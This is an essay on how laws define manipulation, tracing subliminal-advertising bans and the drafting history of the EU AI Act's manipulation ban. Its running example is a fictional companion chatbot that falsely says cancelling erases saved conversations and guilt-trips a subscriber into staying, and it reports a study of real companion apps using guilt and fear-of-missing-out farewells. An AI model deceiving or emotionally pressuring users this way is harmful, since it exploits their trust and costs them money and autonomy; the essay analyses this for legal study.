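# Why legal definitions of manipulation are narrowed or dropped in drafting, and whether any can be tested in AI systems

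## What must a law define before it can forbid manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Legislatures in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have tried to forbid it in subliminal advertising, in "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) and, in this decade, in AI systems that people talk to. Legislators narrowed many of these proposals before passing them, dropped some and broadened a few. Explaining these changes requires knowing what a ban on manipulation contains, because drafters can tighten, loosen or remove each element.

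Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend, and one evening she types that she wants to cancel. The chatbot replies, accurately, that she opened the app on 22 days last month and that a yearly plan would cost her less. It also says that cancelling will erase her saved conversations at once, which is false, since the company keeps them for 90 days. Then, in the voice of the character she has talked to for a year, it says the evenings will be lonely without her. Below the message, the app shows a large coloured button for pausing the plan and a small grey link for ending it. She presses the button, and the charges start again a month later.

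This subscriber is fictional, but such apps produce similar pleas. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an OpenAI model play the user on six popular companion apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with one of six emotional tactics, including guilt and the fear of missing out. Five of the six companies used them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). Leaving a chat is a smaller step than ending a contract, so the figure measures how common these tactics are but not how often they keep people paying.

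### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Did the company persuade her or manipulate her? It depends which part of the reply one looks at.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that she can weigh. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), it works only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. Citing the 22 days and the cheaper yearly plan looks like rational persuasion, but whoever chooses the facts can still steer her decision. If the reply left out that her use had fallen by half since the spring, she was weighing evidence that the other side had selected.

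The claim about the saved conversations is deception, because it causes a false belief. Writers disagree about how deception relates to manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also records the reverse view, that manipulation is a kind of deception. This disagreement hardly matters to a lawmaker, because an investigator can find out whether a statement about how long a company keeps data is true.

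*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as taking away every acceptable option but one. A coercer might, for example, threaten to publish her conversations unless she stays. She would still be thinking clearly when she decided, and could explain afterwards exactly why she gave in. Nothing in the reply is close to coercion.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for a feature of the setting that predictably shifts people's choices without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. Placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is the large button. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. That test is hard to apply to the large button, which exploits haste but is in plain sight.

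The remaining case is the lonely evenings, on which two of the main philosophical accounts disagree. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They consider prompts that the ride-hailing company Uber sent to drivers who were logging off, telling them that demand was high or that they were $10 short of some earnings figure. The prompts exploit people's preoccupation with goals, but Susser and colleagues judge that they are not manipulative because they are neither hidden nor closely targeted. By that reasoning, the chatbot's plea is not manipulative either, because the subscriber can see that she is under pressure to stay. But Susser and colleagues add that they would worry if Uber covertly matched the earnings goals to bills that a driver had coming due. A plea might therefore count as manipulation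 if the app chose it because its logs showed that she was loneliest on Sundays, and she has no way to tell whether it did.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) offered a rival account, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her mental states fall short of those standards. If the software loses nothing when she leaves, guilt at leaving it is a faulty emotion, and the plea is manipulation however openly it is made. Noggle has since extended the theory to cover nagging and other plain pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). In the newer version, such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Not everyone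 is convinced, and philosophers still dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, or even intended.

The common definition of manipulation as influence that "bypasses reason" is too narrow for a law if read literally and too broad if read loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that a literal reading covers hypnosis and all-powerful subliminal adverts, which probably never existed, but misses guilt trips. A loose reading includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Sunstein also doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but argues that an approximate definition is enough for the law if it identifies the forms that deserve regulation.

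### Six elements of a ban

A drafter who takes Sunstein's advice still has to choose the elements of the ban, the conditions a case must meet for it to apply. The six main elements are the technique, the person's awareness, the influencer's intent, the effect on the decision, the harm, and the scope of the law. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that scholarly notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which partly overlap with these six. Technique, effect and scope matter more to a court, which has to decide what somebody did, to whom, and with what result.

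Technique is the conduct itself. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) points out that dark patterns in language models work through wording and tone, whereas older ones worked through screen layout. One example is a chatbot that conveys disappointment when the user resists a suggestion. A ban that lists interface designs would cover the grey link in the subscriber's case but miss the plea, which may have been the main influence on her. If the ban also required that the person be unaware of the influence, the plea would fall outside it for a second reason, because she read it, though the button might still be covered.

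Intent is harder to establish with software than with a salesman. If a chatbot pleads with a user to keep talking, a manager may have ordered it, or the model may have learned to do it in training because its developers rewarded long conversations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* is mainly concerned with manipulation that no designer intended, which it cannot rule out. A law that requires proof of purpose applies to the company only if the manager's order exists and is found, while a law based on what the company could have foreseen may apply in either case.

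Testing for an effect on the decision means asking a counterfactual question, whether she would have cancelled without the influence, and nobody can repeat her decision to find out. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept" because it has happened only if it worked. In the same way, deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief, while lying to them does not. Since success is so hard to establish, they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Legislators can do the same by adding "or is likely to" before the verb.

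Experiments can then help show what is likely. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and that anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment. This is decent evidence that the technique changes behaviour, but a group average can't establish whether this particular woman would have left.

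A harm threshold can pick out the manipulation that is worth a regulator's time, but it can't separate good influence from bad. Rational persuasion can cause harm, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes, and manipulation sometimes benefits its target. The subscriber has lost $20 a month and the evenings, however one values them. If the law requires "significant" harm to the individual, her case very likely fails, unless the court may add up the harm to everyone who received the same message.

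A law's scope determines whom it binds, whom it protects and which decisions it covers. Consumer law readily applies when a company uses a chatbot's plea to influence a paying customer. If a campaign group used the same chatbot and the same plea to get her to sign a petition, consumer law would probably not protect her, although the influence on her mind would be identical.

### General clauses and blacklists

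European consumer law shows how a legislature can combine these elements without relying on the word "manipulation". The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, requires every member state to prohibit unfair business practices towards consumers. The European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page describes it as the EU's overarching law on the subject. The directive is part of the current review of EU consumer law on digital fairness.

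The Directive combines a general clause with a blacklist. The general clause forbids conduct that breaches a broad standard and leaves regulators and courts to apply that standard. The blacklist names practices that are always unlawful.

Under the general clause in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the care that honest traders in the field would take. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. These decisions include keeping a product and exercising a right under a contract, so the clause can cover a failure to cancel.

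In law, the average consumer is a hypothetical person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to the preamble to the European Union's text, this "is not a statistical test", so judges use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react. They don't have to establish what a particular subscriber would otherwise have done, but they could decide that a circumspect adult would ignore a chatbot's sulky messages, whatever experiments show. If a trader could foresee that a group was especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the court considers the average member of that group instead, but loneliness is not one of the listed causes.

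The Directive also identifies two kinds of unfair practice, misleading and aggressive. The false claim about saved conversations is an obvious candidate for the misleading kind. The plea would have to count as aggressive, most plausibly as undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider timing and persistence, whether the trader knowingly exploited a grave misfortune the consumer had suffered, and any onerous obstacles to ending a contract. The grey link might be such an obstacle. The drafters had no reason in 2005 to consider whether a chatbot holds a position of power over somebody who is fond of it.

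In the European Union, courts or authorities can order a trader to stop without proof of negligence or of two of the elements that cause the most trouble, intent and actual harm. Nor does an order require that the consumer be unaware of the influence. It depends almost entirely on the effect of the trader's conduct, and the phrase "likely to" means that this effect need not have occurred.

The blacklist is in Annex I. Only the practices on it are unfair without a case-by-case assessment, and only a revision of the Directive can change it. One entry, cited in the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, bans creating the false impression that a consumer has won a prize. Another is close to the chatbot's plea. It forbids a trader to tell a consumer explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless the consumer buys. A regulator need not show that the statement influenced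 anyone. But the wording fits a doorstep salesman, and it doesn't cover pleas to stay subscribed or claims of hurt feelings. Blacklists generally give certainty only about practices that drafters have already seen, so the general clause has to cover new ones.

### How a text shrinks

Suppose a legislature starts with a one-line bill that bans companies from using a chatbot to manipulate customers into keeping a subscription. Drafters can cut it back in four ways. They can narrow the conduct it covers, for instance to false statements about cancelling, which would leave out a chatbot that pleads with the customer to stay. They can raise the threshold by requiring that the company acted on purpose or that the customer suffered serious financial harm. The plea would still count as manipulation, but a case over $20 a month would not meet the harm requirement. They can exempt whatever another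 law already covers, which may leave the ban looking broad while it applies to very little. Finally, they can delete the clause.

The 2005 Directive contains an exemption of this sort. Where a more specific EU rule governs some aspect of unfair practices, that rule prevails. The preamble also exempts accepted marketing, including legitimate product placement and incentives that do not impair consumers' ability to make an informed decision.

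The way a ban is cut is weak evidence of why it was cut. Drafters who could not agree on what manipulation is would probably narrow the conduct covered, and an exemption suggests that the ban overlapped with existing law. But a lobbyist who wants a ban gone may settle for a harm threshold that nobody can prove has been met, and a deletion alone gives no reason. The successive drafts therefore have to be read alongside any explanation that the people who changed them gave at the time. Changes that widen a ban are evidence too. If drafters remove a requirement of intent, they evidently thought they could define the rest well enough without it.

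Where to find those drafts depends on the legislative procedure. In the EU, the Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a text. The elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers each settle on their own amendments. Negotiators for both then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to negotiate a compromise, and Parliament and Council must adopt the same wording before it becomes law. A clause can therefore exist in three versions before the final one. In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, committees amend or replace it, and in most states a second chamber can change it again before the governor signs or vetoes it. If a bill fails because it runs out of time, its sponsor can file it again in a later session, often with different wording. Comparing the two texts may provide the best available clue to why the earlier one failed.

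## How did bans on subliminal advertising work without a definition?

The oldest of these bans concern subliminal advertising, in which a message appears too briefly or too faintly for people to notice. In September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had used it successfully in a cinema. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* recounts his claim that he flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, for 1/3,000 of a second each time. Popcorn sales supposedly rose by about 57% and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%.

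There was never much evidence for these numbers. Vicary did not disclose how he had controlled the experiment, according to First Things' *Eat Popcorn*, and in 1962 he backed away from it in an interview with *Advertising Age*. Discover reports that he conceded he had collected too little data to mean anything, whereas Scientific American reports that he admitted faking the study.

Meanwhile, broadcasters had started trying the technique. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported at the time that one television station had been experimenting with it for two months. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, knew nothing about the experiment, and lawmakers feared the technique could be used for political tricks. In January 1958 Vicary's company gave members of Congress and officials a demonstration. It assured them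 that flashed words could not turn a Republican into a Democrat, though they could get people out to vote.

### From two failed bills to a toy advert

*First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* (Schiller, 2017), a law review article first printed in 1982-83, documents much of the American legal record. Schiller believed, on thin evidence, that hidden messages saturated American media, but the article is useful on what officials did. In the late 1950s, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills to ban subliminal messages and punish their use. Both died in committee. Congressman William Dawson asked the FCC for an immediate moratorium. The agency only advised stations to use "caution", though it told a senator it had the legal power to go further.

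The broadcasters' trade association moved faster, banning subliminal messages in its radio and television codes in May 1958, eight months after Vicary's press conference. But it provided no means of enforcement and never looked for violations. Schiller does not explain why the bills failed, and Vicary's confession came too late to be the reason. The industry's code may have given Congress an excuse to leave the matter alone, but this is a guess based on the timing.

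The FCC did not condemn subliminal advertising until 1974, after a scandal over an advert for a game called Husker-Du. Several television stations had run the advert before Christmas 1973 with the words "Get it" superimposed too briefly to notice. The company selling the game blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the advert. In a public notice that January, the FCC called the use of subliminal perception "inconsistent with the obligations of a licensee" and contrary to the public interest, and said that "whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

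Those sentences neither define "subliminal perception" nor require most of the elements that make manipulation hard to prove. Nobody has to show that the message changed a decision or harmed anyone, and the FCC presumes intent to deceive from the use of the technique. But the notice lacked the force of a regulation, and it bound only broadcasters, who might not know what an advertiser had put on the tape.

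For decades the federal rulebook contained an entry headed "Subliminal perception". The entry, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* (2025), only cited the 1974 notice and a later information bulletin. In August 2025 the FCC adopted an order to delete it, along with dozens of similar entries, unless significant objections came in. The agency explained in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) that the entries existed only for reference and that removing them would leave the policies in place.

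### The British and European wording

British law takes the opposite approach and describes the technique without using the word "subliminal". The *Communications Act 2003* requires the regulator, Ofcom, to set programme standards that keep radio and television free of techniques that could get a message across to the audience, or affect people's minds in some other way, when they are not "aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". Again, the text requires no proof of intent, effect or harm.

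The words "or fully aware" could extend the British rule well beyond subliminal messages. Somebody who watches an advert chosen to suit her personality is aware of the advert, but a court could reasonably find that she is not fully aware of what has occurred. The Act leaves Ofcom to turn the objective into a workable standard.

The European Union's rule is the shortest. Its 1989 directive on television broadcasting says: "Advertising shall not use subliminal techniques." The later Audiovisual Media Services Directive keeps the ban and applies it to "audiovisual commercial communications", which include sponsorship and product placement. Both directives define surreptitious advertising, the disguised display of products within programmes, but not subliminal techniques. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, found that the term had no established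 meaning in earlier EU law.

### Who enforced them?

The American evidence suggests that hardly anyone was caught breaking the bans. When Schiller called the FCC in 1981, a compliance officer replied that "no one has been caught doing it yet" and that there were no decisions or pending court cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had received no complaints from rival advertisers since 1974. A lawyer there told Schiller that the FTC would need proof that somebody had used the technique intentionally and that it had a significant impact on commerce. This is much harder to prove than what the FCC's notice required.

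The best-known investigation came during the 2000 presidential campaign, when a Republican television advert attacking Al Gore briefly displayed the word "RATS". The FCC wrote to stations asking whether they had run the advert, how often, and whether anyone there had known about the word. According to CBS News, the FCC also reminded them of the 1974 policy but said it had reached no conclusion. The FCC had no power over the campaign itself. In March 2001 the head of its enforcement bureau wrote to Senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux about the complaint, and the FCC (2001) listed the letter among its daily business. No station is known to have received a penalty.

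The small number of cases might mean that hardly anyone uses subliminal messages, or that hardly anyone checks for them. At a hearing in 1981, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies testified that the practice did not exist, then admitted that he knew of nobody who reviewed commercials for it. Free speech law may also have discouraged investigation. Wilson Key, who wrote popular books about sexual images supposedly hidden in adverts, alleged that the FCC had once refused to investigate because the law forbids it to censor broadcasts. But Key was not a neutral witness, and the FCC's later letters to stations show that it did not regard the censorship rule as a complete bar.

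### What the experiments found

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is strong enough to affect what a person does but too weak for her to report noticing it. To test this, researchers show the stimulus to one group and not to another, ask participants whether they perceived anything, and look for a difference in behaviour.

Any effects of subliminal messages are much weaker than popular accounts suggest. Reviewing the research, Bermúdez and colleagues report that traces of a stimulus tend to vanish within 100 milliseconds, and that it seems to trigger an action only if the person already intends to perform it. Flashing the word "drink" might therefore prompt a cinemagoer who was already about to get a drink, but it wouldn't make someone want one. In an early test, the BBC broadcast a four-word news item subliminally and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 who replied, 150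 thought they had perceived the message and 20 got it right, according to testimony that Schiller quotes. Fewer than 5% of respondents therefore identified it, and the test didn't measure whether the message influenced anyone.

Some experiments have found that subliminal cues can affect behavior. In one that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, a car signaled its energy consumption to the driver through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. Driving economy improved significantly on the routes with vibrations, even among drivers who reported not feeling them. But the drivers were presumably willing to save fuel, and the vibrations gave them useful information, so the result is weak evidence that subliminal advertising can sell products.

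Stronger claims about unconscious influence still circulate. A 2026 article warned that AI negotiating agents might exploit such influence. It relied in part on a well-known 1996 study of priming, in which exposure to a cue affects a person's later behaviour without their realising. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) called the evidence "surprisingly weak".

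Perception also varies, so a stimulus can be subliminal for one viewer and obvious to another, or obvious to the same viewer only when they aren't tired or distracted. This makes a precise legal definition difficult, because a limit in milliseconds would cover some visible messages and miss some invisible ones. That may be one reason why drafters left the term undefined, although none of them is on record saying so.

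### A narrow and a broad meaning

The missing definition began to matter when the EU put the term "subliminal techniques" into its AI Act. Texas legislators later removed the same term from their own AI bill. Bermúdez and colleagues describe two ways to read the term.

Under their narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if it is meant to change what someone does through a stimulus she does not notice. Vicary's slogans qualify, and so do the seat vibrations, at least for the drivers who did not feel them. Under the broad definition, a technique can be subliminal even if the person notices the stimulus, as long as she is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things: the attempt to influence her, how the influence works, or its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs.

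One experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues discuss falls only under the broad definition. Researchers predicted Facebook users' personalities from their data and showed them adverts for the same make-up retailer with different slogans. Extroverts saw a line about dancing as if nobody were watching, while introverts read that beauty doesn't have to shout. The users knew they were seeing an advert, but not that its slogan was chosen to match their profile. Bermúdez and colleagues report that matched adverts led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, though they note that other researchers have questioned the method. Another experiment changed only the order of 30 search results and shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing. If even a fraction of these effects is real, the narrow definition covers only the weakest techniques.

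The two definitions give different results for the companion chatbot's plea about lonely evenings. The narrow definition excludes the plea because the subscriber reads it. If the company had tested hundreds of farewells on other users and kept the one that best prevented cancellations, she would probably not know how the influence worked, and the broad definition would include it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, prefer the broad definition for this sort of reason, since a person can notice a stimulus and still be manipulated by it. Denemark, in *Regulating the Unseen*, goes further and also counts deepfakes and the amplification of messages by bots as subliminal methods.

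One objection to the broad definition is that it might cover nearly all advertising, because most people don't know how any advert works on them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a technique must produce this unawareness predictably, and that the AI Act would prohibit only techniques that also distort behaviour in a way likely to cause harm. The second reply is better, but it applies only to laws with those extra elements, and the EU television rule has none of them. If a court read the rule's six words broadly, they would ban a great deal of ordinary targeted advertising, which is a good reason to read them narrowly.

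### Does a ban pass easily because it forbids little?

These rules may have survived because nobody lost anything by them. If a ban covers only flashed slogans, and flashed slogans barely work, advertisers have little reason to fight it. The broadcasters' quick adoption of a code fits this explanation. So does the support of the brewer Schlitz, the Wine Institute and the distillers' trade council for a ban on subliminal advertising for alcohol, which the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms proposed in 1980.

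They were in the minority, though. Coors, Seagram and the advertising agencies' association, among others, opposed the ban because it forbade so little. They argued that subliminal adverts did not exist or that other rules already dealt with them, so a new rule would be a needless burden. The president of the American Advertising Federation added that the Reagan administration had promised not to issue regulations unless they were clearly necessary. A ban that forbids little meets less opposition, but it also gives the remaining opponents their best argument, which is that the ban is unnecessary.

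The two House bills also count against the theory. They failed while stations were openly experimenting, when a ban would have stopped something. As far as anyone can tell, they differed from the texts that were adopted in carrying penalties, not in having a wider definition. The 1958 code had no enforcement, the 1974 notice was not a regulation, and the British Act requires a regulator to write standards. These few cases prove little, but weak sanctions explain the outcomes at least as well as narrow wording does.

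Bans could pass even when they defined the term. The alcohol bureau eventually settled on a narrow meaning and adopted its rule with a definition, which covered messages in images or sounds so brief that people cannot perceive them at a normal level of awareness. The British formula shows that a legislature can also pass a much more open definition, provided it lets the regulator decide how far "fully aware" extends.

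## How did the wording of the EU AI Act's manipulation ban change?

The European Union revived the term "subliminal techniques" in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that bans a few uses outright and regulates others according to their risk. The ban on manipulation is first on the list of banned uses. It has five main versions: a leaked draft, the Commission's official proposal, the Council's position, Parliament's position, and Article 5(1)(a), which became law in 2024. The ban narrowed sharply between the leaked draft and the official proposal. Later drafters widened most of its elements again, but also required the harm to be more serious.

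| Element | Leaked draft, January 2021 | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Choice architectures and other parts of an interface | Subliminal techniques | Subliminal techniques | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | As Parliament |
| Awareness | No condition | Technique must be beyond the person's consciousness | As Commission | Condition attached only to subliminal techniques | As Parliament |
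| Intent | Not required | System must aim to distort behaviour | Aim or effect | Aim or effect | Aim or effect |
| Effect on the decision | Person acts, forms an opinion or decides to her detriment | Material distortion of behaviour | As Commission | Material distortion that appreciably impairs informed choice and changes the decision | As Parliament |
| Harm | Any "detriment" | Physical or psychological, actual or likely | Physical or psychological, actual or "reasonably likely" | "Significant" harm of any kind, actual or likely | "Significant" harm of any kind, actual or "reasonably likely" |
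| Groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Exemptions in the article | Public security, where the law authorises it | None | None | Approved therapy with consent, for subliminal techniques only | None |

### The draft that leaked

The first version leaked on 14 April 2021, a week before the official announcement, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021). Tech Monitor reported that the draft dated from January. As reproduced in hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), the draft banned AI systems "designed or used in a manner that manipulates" people's behaviour, opinions or decisions through "choice architectures or other elements of user interfaces". A choice architecture is the way a person's options are arranged, such as the order of plans on a page or the size of a button. The ban applied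 if the system caused a person to act, form an opinion or take a decision to their detriment.

This ban was wide because it required neither a purpose nor a lack of awareness, and any detriment was enough. It also covered opinions, while consumer law protects economic decisions, so it might have reached an app that steered somebody's vote. The woman who tried to cancel her companion chatbot would have had a good case, because the large pause button and the small grey link are clear examples of choice architecture and they cost her money. Even the plea about lonely evenings might have counted, if a court accepted that a chatbot's replies are part of its user interface.

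The preamble added a counterfactual test, under which manipulation should be illegal when it led people to a harmful decision "that they would not have taken otherwise". The draft also exempted the state from the ban where the law authorised manipulation to protect public security, provided there were safeguards for other people's rights.

Some readers found the wording alarming, and others found it vague. Hogan Lovells warned that the broad definitions could affect a wide variety of companies operating online. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, told the BBC in *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* that technology firms using AI to manipulate users might have to change their practices. The policy analyst Daniel Leufer asked on Twitter, "How do we determine what is to somebody's detriment? And who assesses this?" These questions are hard to answer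 because an evening spent talking to a chatbot may be a loss to one user and a comfort to another, and the draft gave regulators no way to tell the two cases apart.

### What the Commission published

The official proposal of 21 April was much narrower. It banned AI that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort somebody's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or another. It no longer mentioned interfaces or opinions. A regulator would now have to show that the person was unaware of the technique, that the system was meant to distort her behaviour, and that the harm was physical or psychological. The subscriber's case fails the first test because she read the plea and saw both the button and the link. It also fails the last, unless she can show that another month with the chatbot damaged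 her health.

The new text was wider in two respects. It covered harm to a third party, so a company could not defend itself by pointing out that the manipulated person was unhurt. It also dropped the exemption for public security, so the ban on subliminal AI applied to police forces as well as advertisers.

Public criticism is very unlikely to have been the reason the Commission cut so much. Leufer and the others saw the draft only a week before the proposal came out, when it was already three months old, so the Commission may have rewritten the clause long before anyone outside complained about it. Its own lawyers could have had the same worry about "detriment", since physical and psychological harm are easier to establish. The leaked draft also set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which gave the drafters good reason to want clear limits on the ban.

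Overlap with existing law explains the removal of interfaces from the leaked ban better than vagueness does. Interfaces were the most concrete part of that ban, since an inspector can look at a screen and measure a button. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices already applied to manipulative design in sales to consumers, and the Council later wrote this division between the two laws into the preamble.

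Politics may also have played a part. The leaked list included a ban on indiscriminate surveillance, which shrank to a ban on police use of real-time biometric identification, with exceptions. Difficulty in defining manipulation would not explain that change. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) recounts an earlier episode in which the Commission's expert group on AI dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations, and members described pressure from industry. This is evidence that industry disliked bans in general, but not that anyone lobbied against the words "choice architectures".

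### Truck drivers and a talking doll

The Commission gave an example of each of its two manipulation bans in briefings, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both "border on the fantastical". In the first, a haulage company plays an inaudible sound in its drivers' cabs to make them drive longer than is healthy and safe, and uses AI to find the frequency that works best. In the second, for the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, a doll with a built-in voice assistant encourages a child to do increasingly dangerous things under the guise of a game.

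The truck example satisfies every element, because the drivers can't hear the sound, the company's purpose is plain, and tired drivers crash. But no such sound is known to exist. Even if somebody found one, it would probably not sway a driver who wants to stop for the night, since subliminal cues seem to work only on people who are already willing. The doll example is more plausible, but it isn't subliminal, because the child hears every word. The Commission evidently accepted that open influence could be manipulative, but applied that idea only to children and a few other groups. It protected other adults only from subliminal techniques, which hardly anyone could use on them.

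By this time Veale no longer expected technology firms to have to change much. He and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the manipulation bans "may have little practical impact", mainly because of the conditions on harm and intent.

On one philosophical account, manipulation has four features: the manipulator acts intentionally, covertly makes use of another person's decision-making, does so for the manipulator's own ends, and exploits some vulnerability. The proposal contained versions of most of these, but its ban applied only if someone was likely to suffer physical or psychological harm, whether or not the manipulator gained anything. The ban would therefore not have covered a firm that covertly steered millions of people for its own profit, as long as no individual was likely to be harmed in either way.

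Harm can also build up gradually. An app that takes a little more of a teenager's sleep every week may never cause one event serious enough to bring a case over. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare this with domestic abuse law, which has shifted its focus from single assaults to patterns of control. They also read the preamble as excluding harm that arises from how users treat one another, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app, because it ruled out presuming intent when the distortion came from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control. Finally, they find it unclear whom the ban binds when one company's software classifies people by their emotional state and a second company uses the classification to hurt them.

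They expected vendors to get around the intent requirement. A vendor can sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation, and few vendors would admit they intended that. Vendors already disguise software for spying on a partner as a tool for keeping track of children.

They suggested replacing the harm test with a standard like the one in Canadian privacy law, which lets companies use personal data only for purposes that "a reasonable person would consider" appropriate. This would have covered more practices, but it would also have brought back Leufer's question of who decides. A reasonable-person test is workable when courts have years to develop it through cases, but it is less suited to a new law with heavy fines. Under the harm condition, despite its gaps, companies at least know what they must avoid causing.

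They also pointed out that the bans closely resembled the 2005 directive. The proposal extended the directive's protection to decisions unrelated to buying, and it covered the sale of manipulative systems as well as their use. But most manipulation outside shops and contracts does no bodily or psychiatric damage that anyone could prove, so the harm condition undid much of the extension.

### The Council drops the need for intent

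The Council was first to widen the text. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, asked the other governments for comments in October 2021, and 18 member states replied in writing. The compromise that followed, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), extended the ban from techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour to those used "with the objective to or the effect of" distorting it. Under this wording, a company whose chatbot had learned in training to keep people talking could break the law even if nobody had intended the chatbot to do so.

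The Slovenian presidency listed its main changes in a covering note. It mentioned the companion ban and the ban on social scoring but gave no reason for removing the intent requirement, which was arguably the document's most important change to the manipulation ban.

The Council's revised preamble still said that intention may not be presumed where the distortion results from external factors outside the company's control, but it now defined these as factors that the company could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. In practice this comes close to a foreseeability standard. The preamble also made clear that the harm need not be intended, and it recognised harms "that may be accumulated over time". Both points answer objections that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had raised a few months earlier. It is unclear whether the national officials had read them, and they could have followed the 2005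 directive instead, which already worked without intent and was a more readily available model.

The same preamble does give overlap with existing law as the reason for leaving out financial harm. It describes the ban as complementary to the 2005 directive, under which unfair practices that cause consumers "economic or financial harms" are illegal with or without AI. That is a fairly good reason in the case of the subscriber, who can claim her $20 back under consumer law. But consumer law doesn't help someone whom a chatbot talks into giving her savings to a political movement, because she isn't acting as a consumer.

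Some edits widened the ban, but another changed the proposal's requirement that harm be "likely" to "reasonably likely", again without explanation in the note.

The article had barely changed further by the time ministers adopted the Council's position in December 2022, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) rewrote the preamble. Subliminal techniques now included ways of impairing a person's choices that she is not aware of, "or even if aware not able to control or resist", such as through virtual reality or brain-machine interfaces. This fits poorly with the article, which still required the technique to be beyond a person's consciousness. A preamble can guide a court in reading an article but can't overrule it, so the governments had in effect admitted that "subliminal" was too narrow but left the word in the article.

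They also added two reassurances that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and that "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with the law should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The second seems to respond to concerns about advertising, though there is no explanation of its origin in the Council's covering note. It is an almost circular limit, since it protects practices that are already legal, but it may discourage a regulator from bringing a doubtful case. The member states' ambassadors had approved the whole package unanimously, so by the end no government objected to dropping intent strongly enough to oppose the package.

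A separate change restored part of the exemption that the leaked draft had given the state. The Council excluded national security from the entire Act, arguing that the EU treaties leave it to the member states, a reason unrelated to the meaning of manipulation. The Act still covered ordinary policing and public security.

### Parliament adds manipulation by name

Until June 2023, no official version of the article banning manipulation used the word. On 14 June, Parliament passed amendments that added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban alongside subliminal ones. Only subliminal techniques now had to be beyond a person's consciousness, so a plea that somebody reads and understands could in principle be illegal again.

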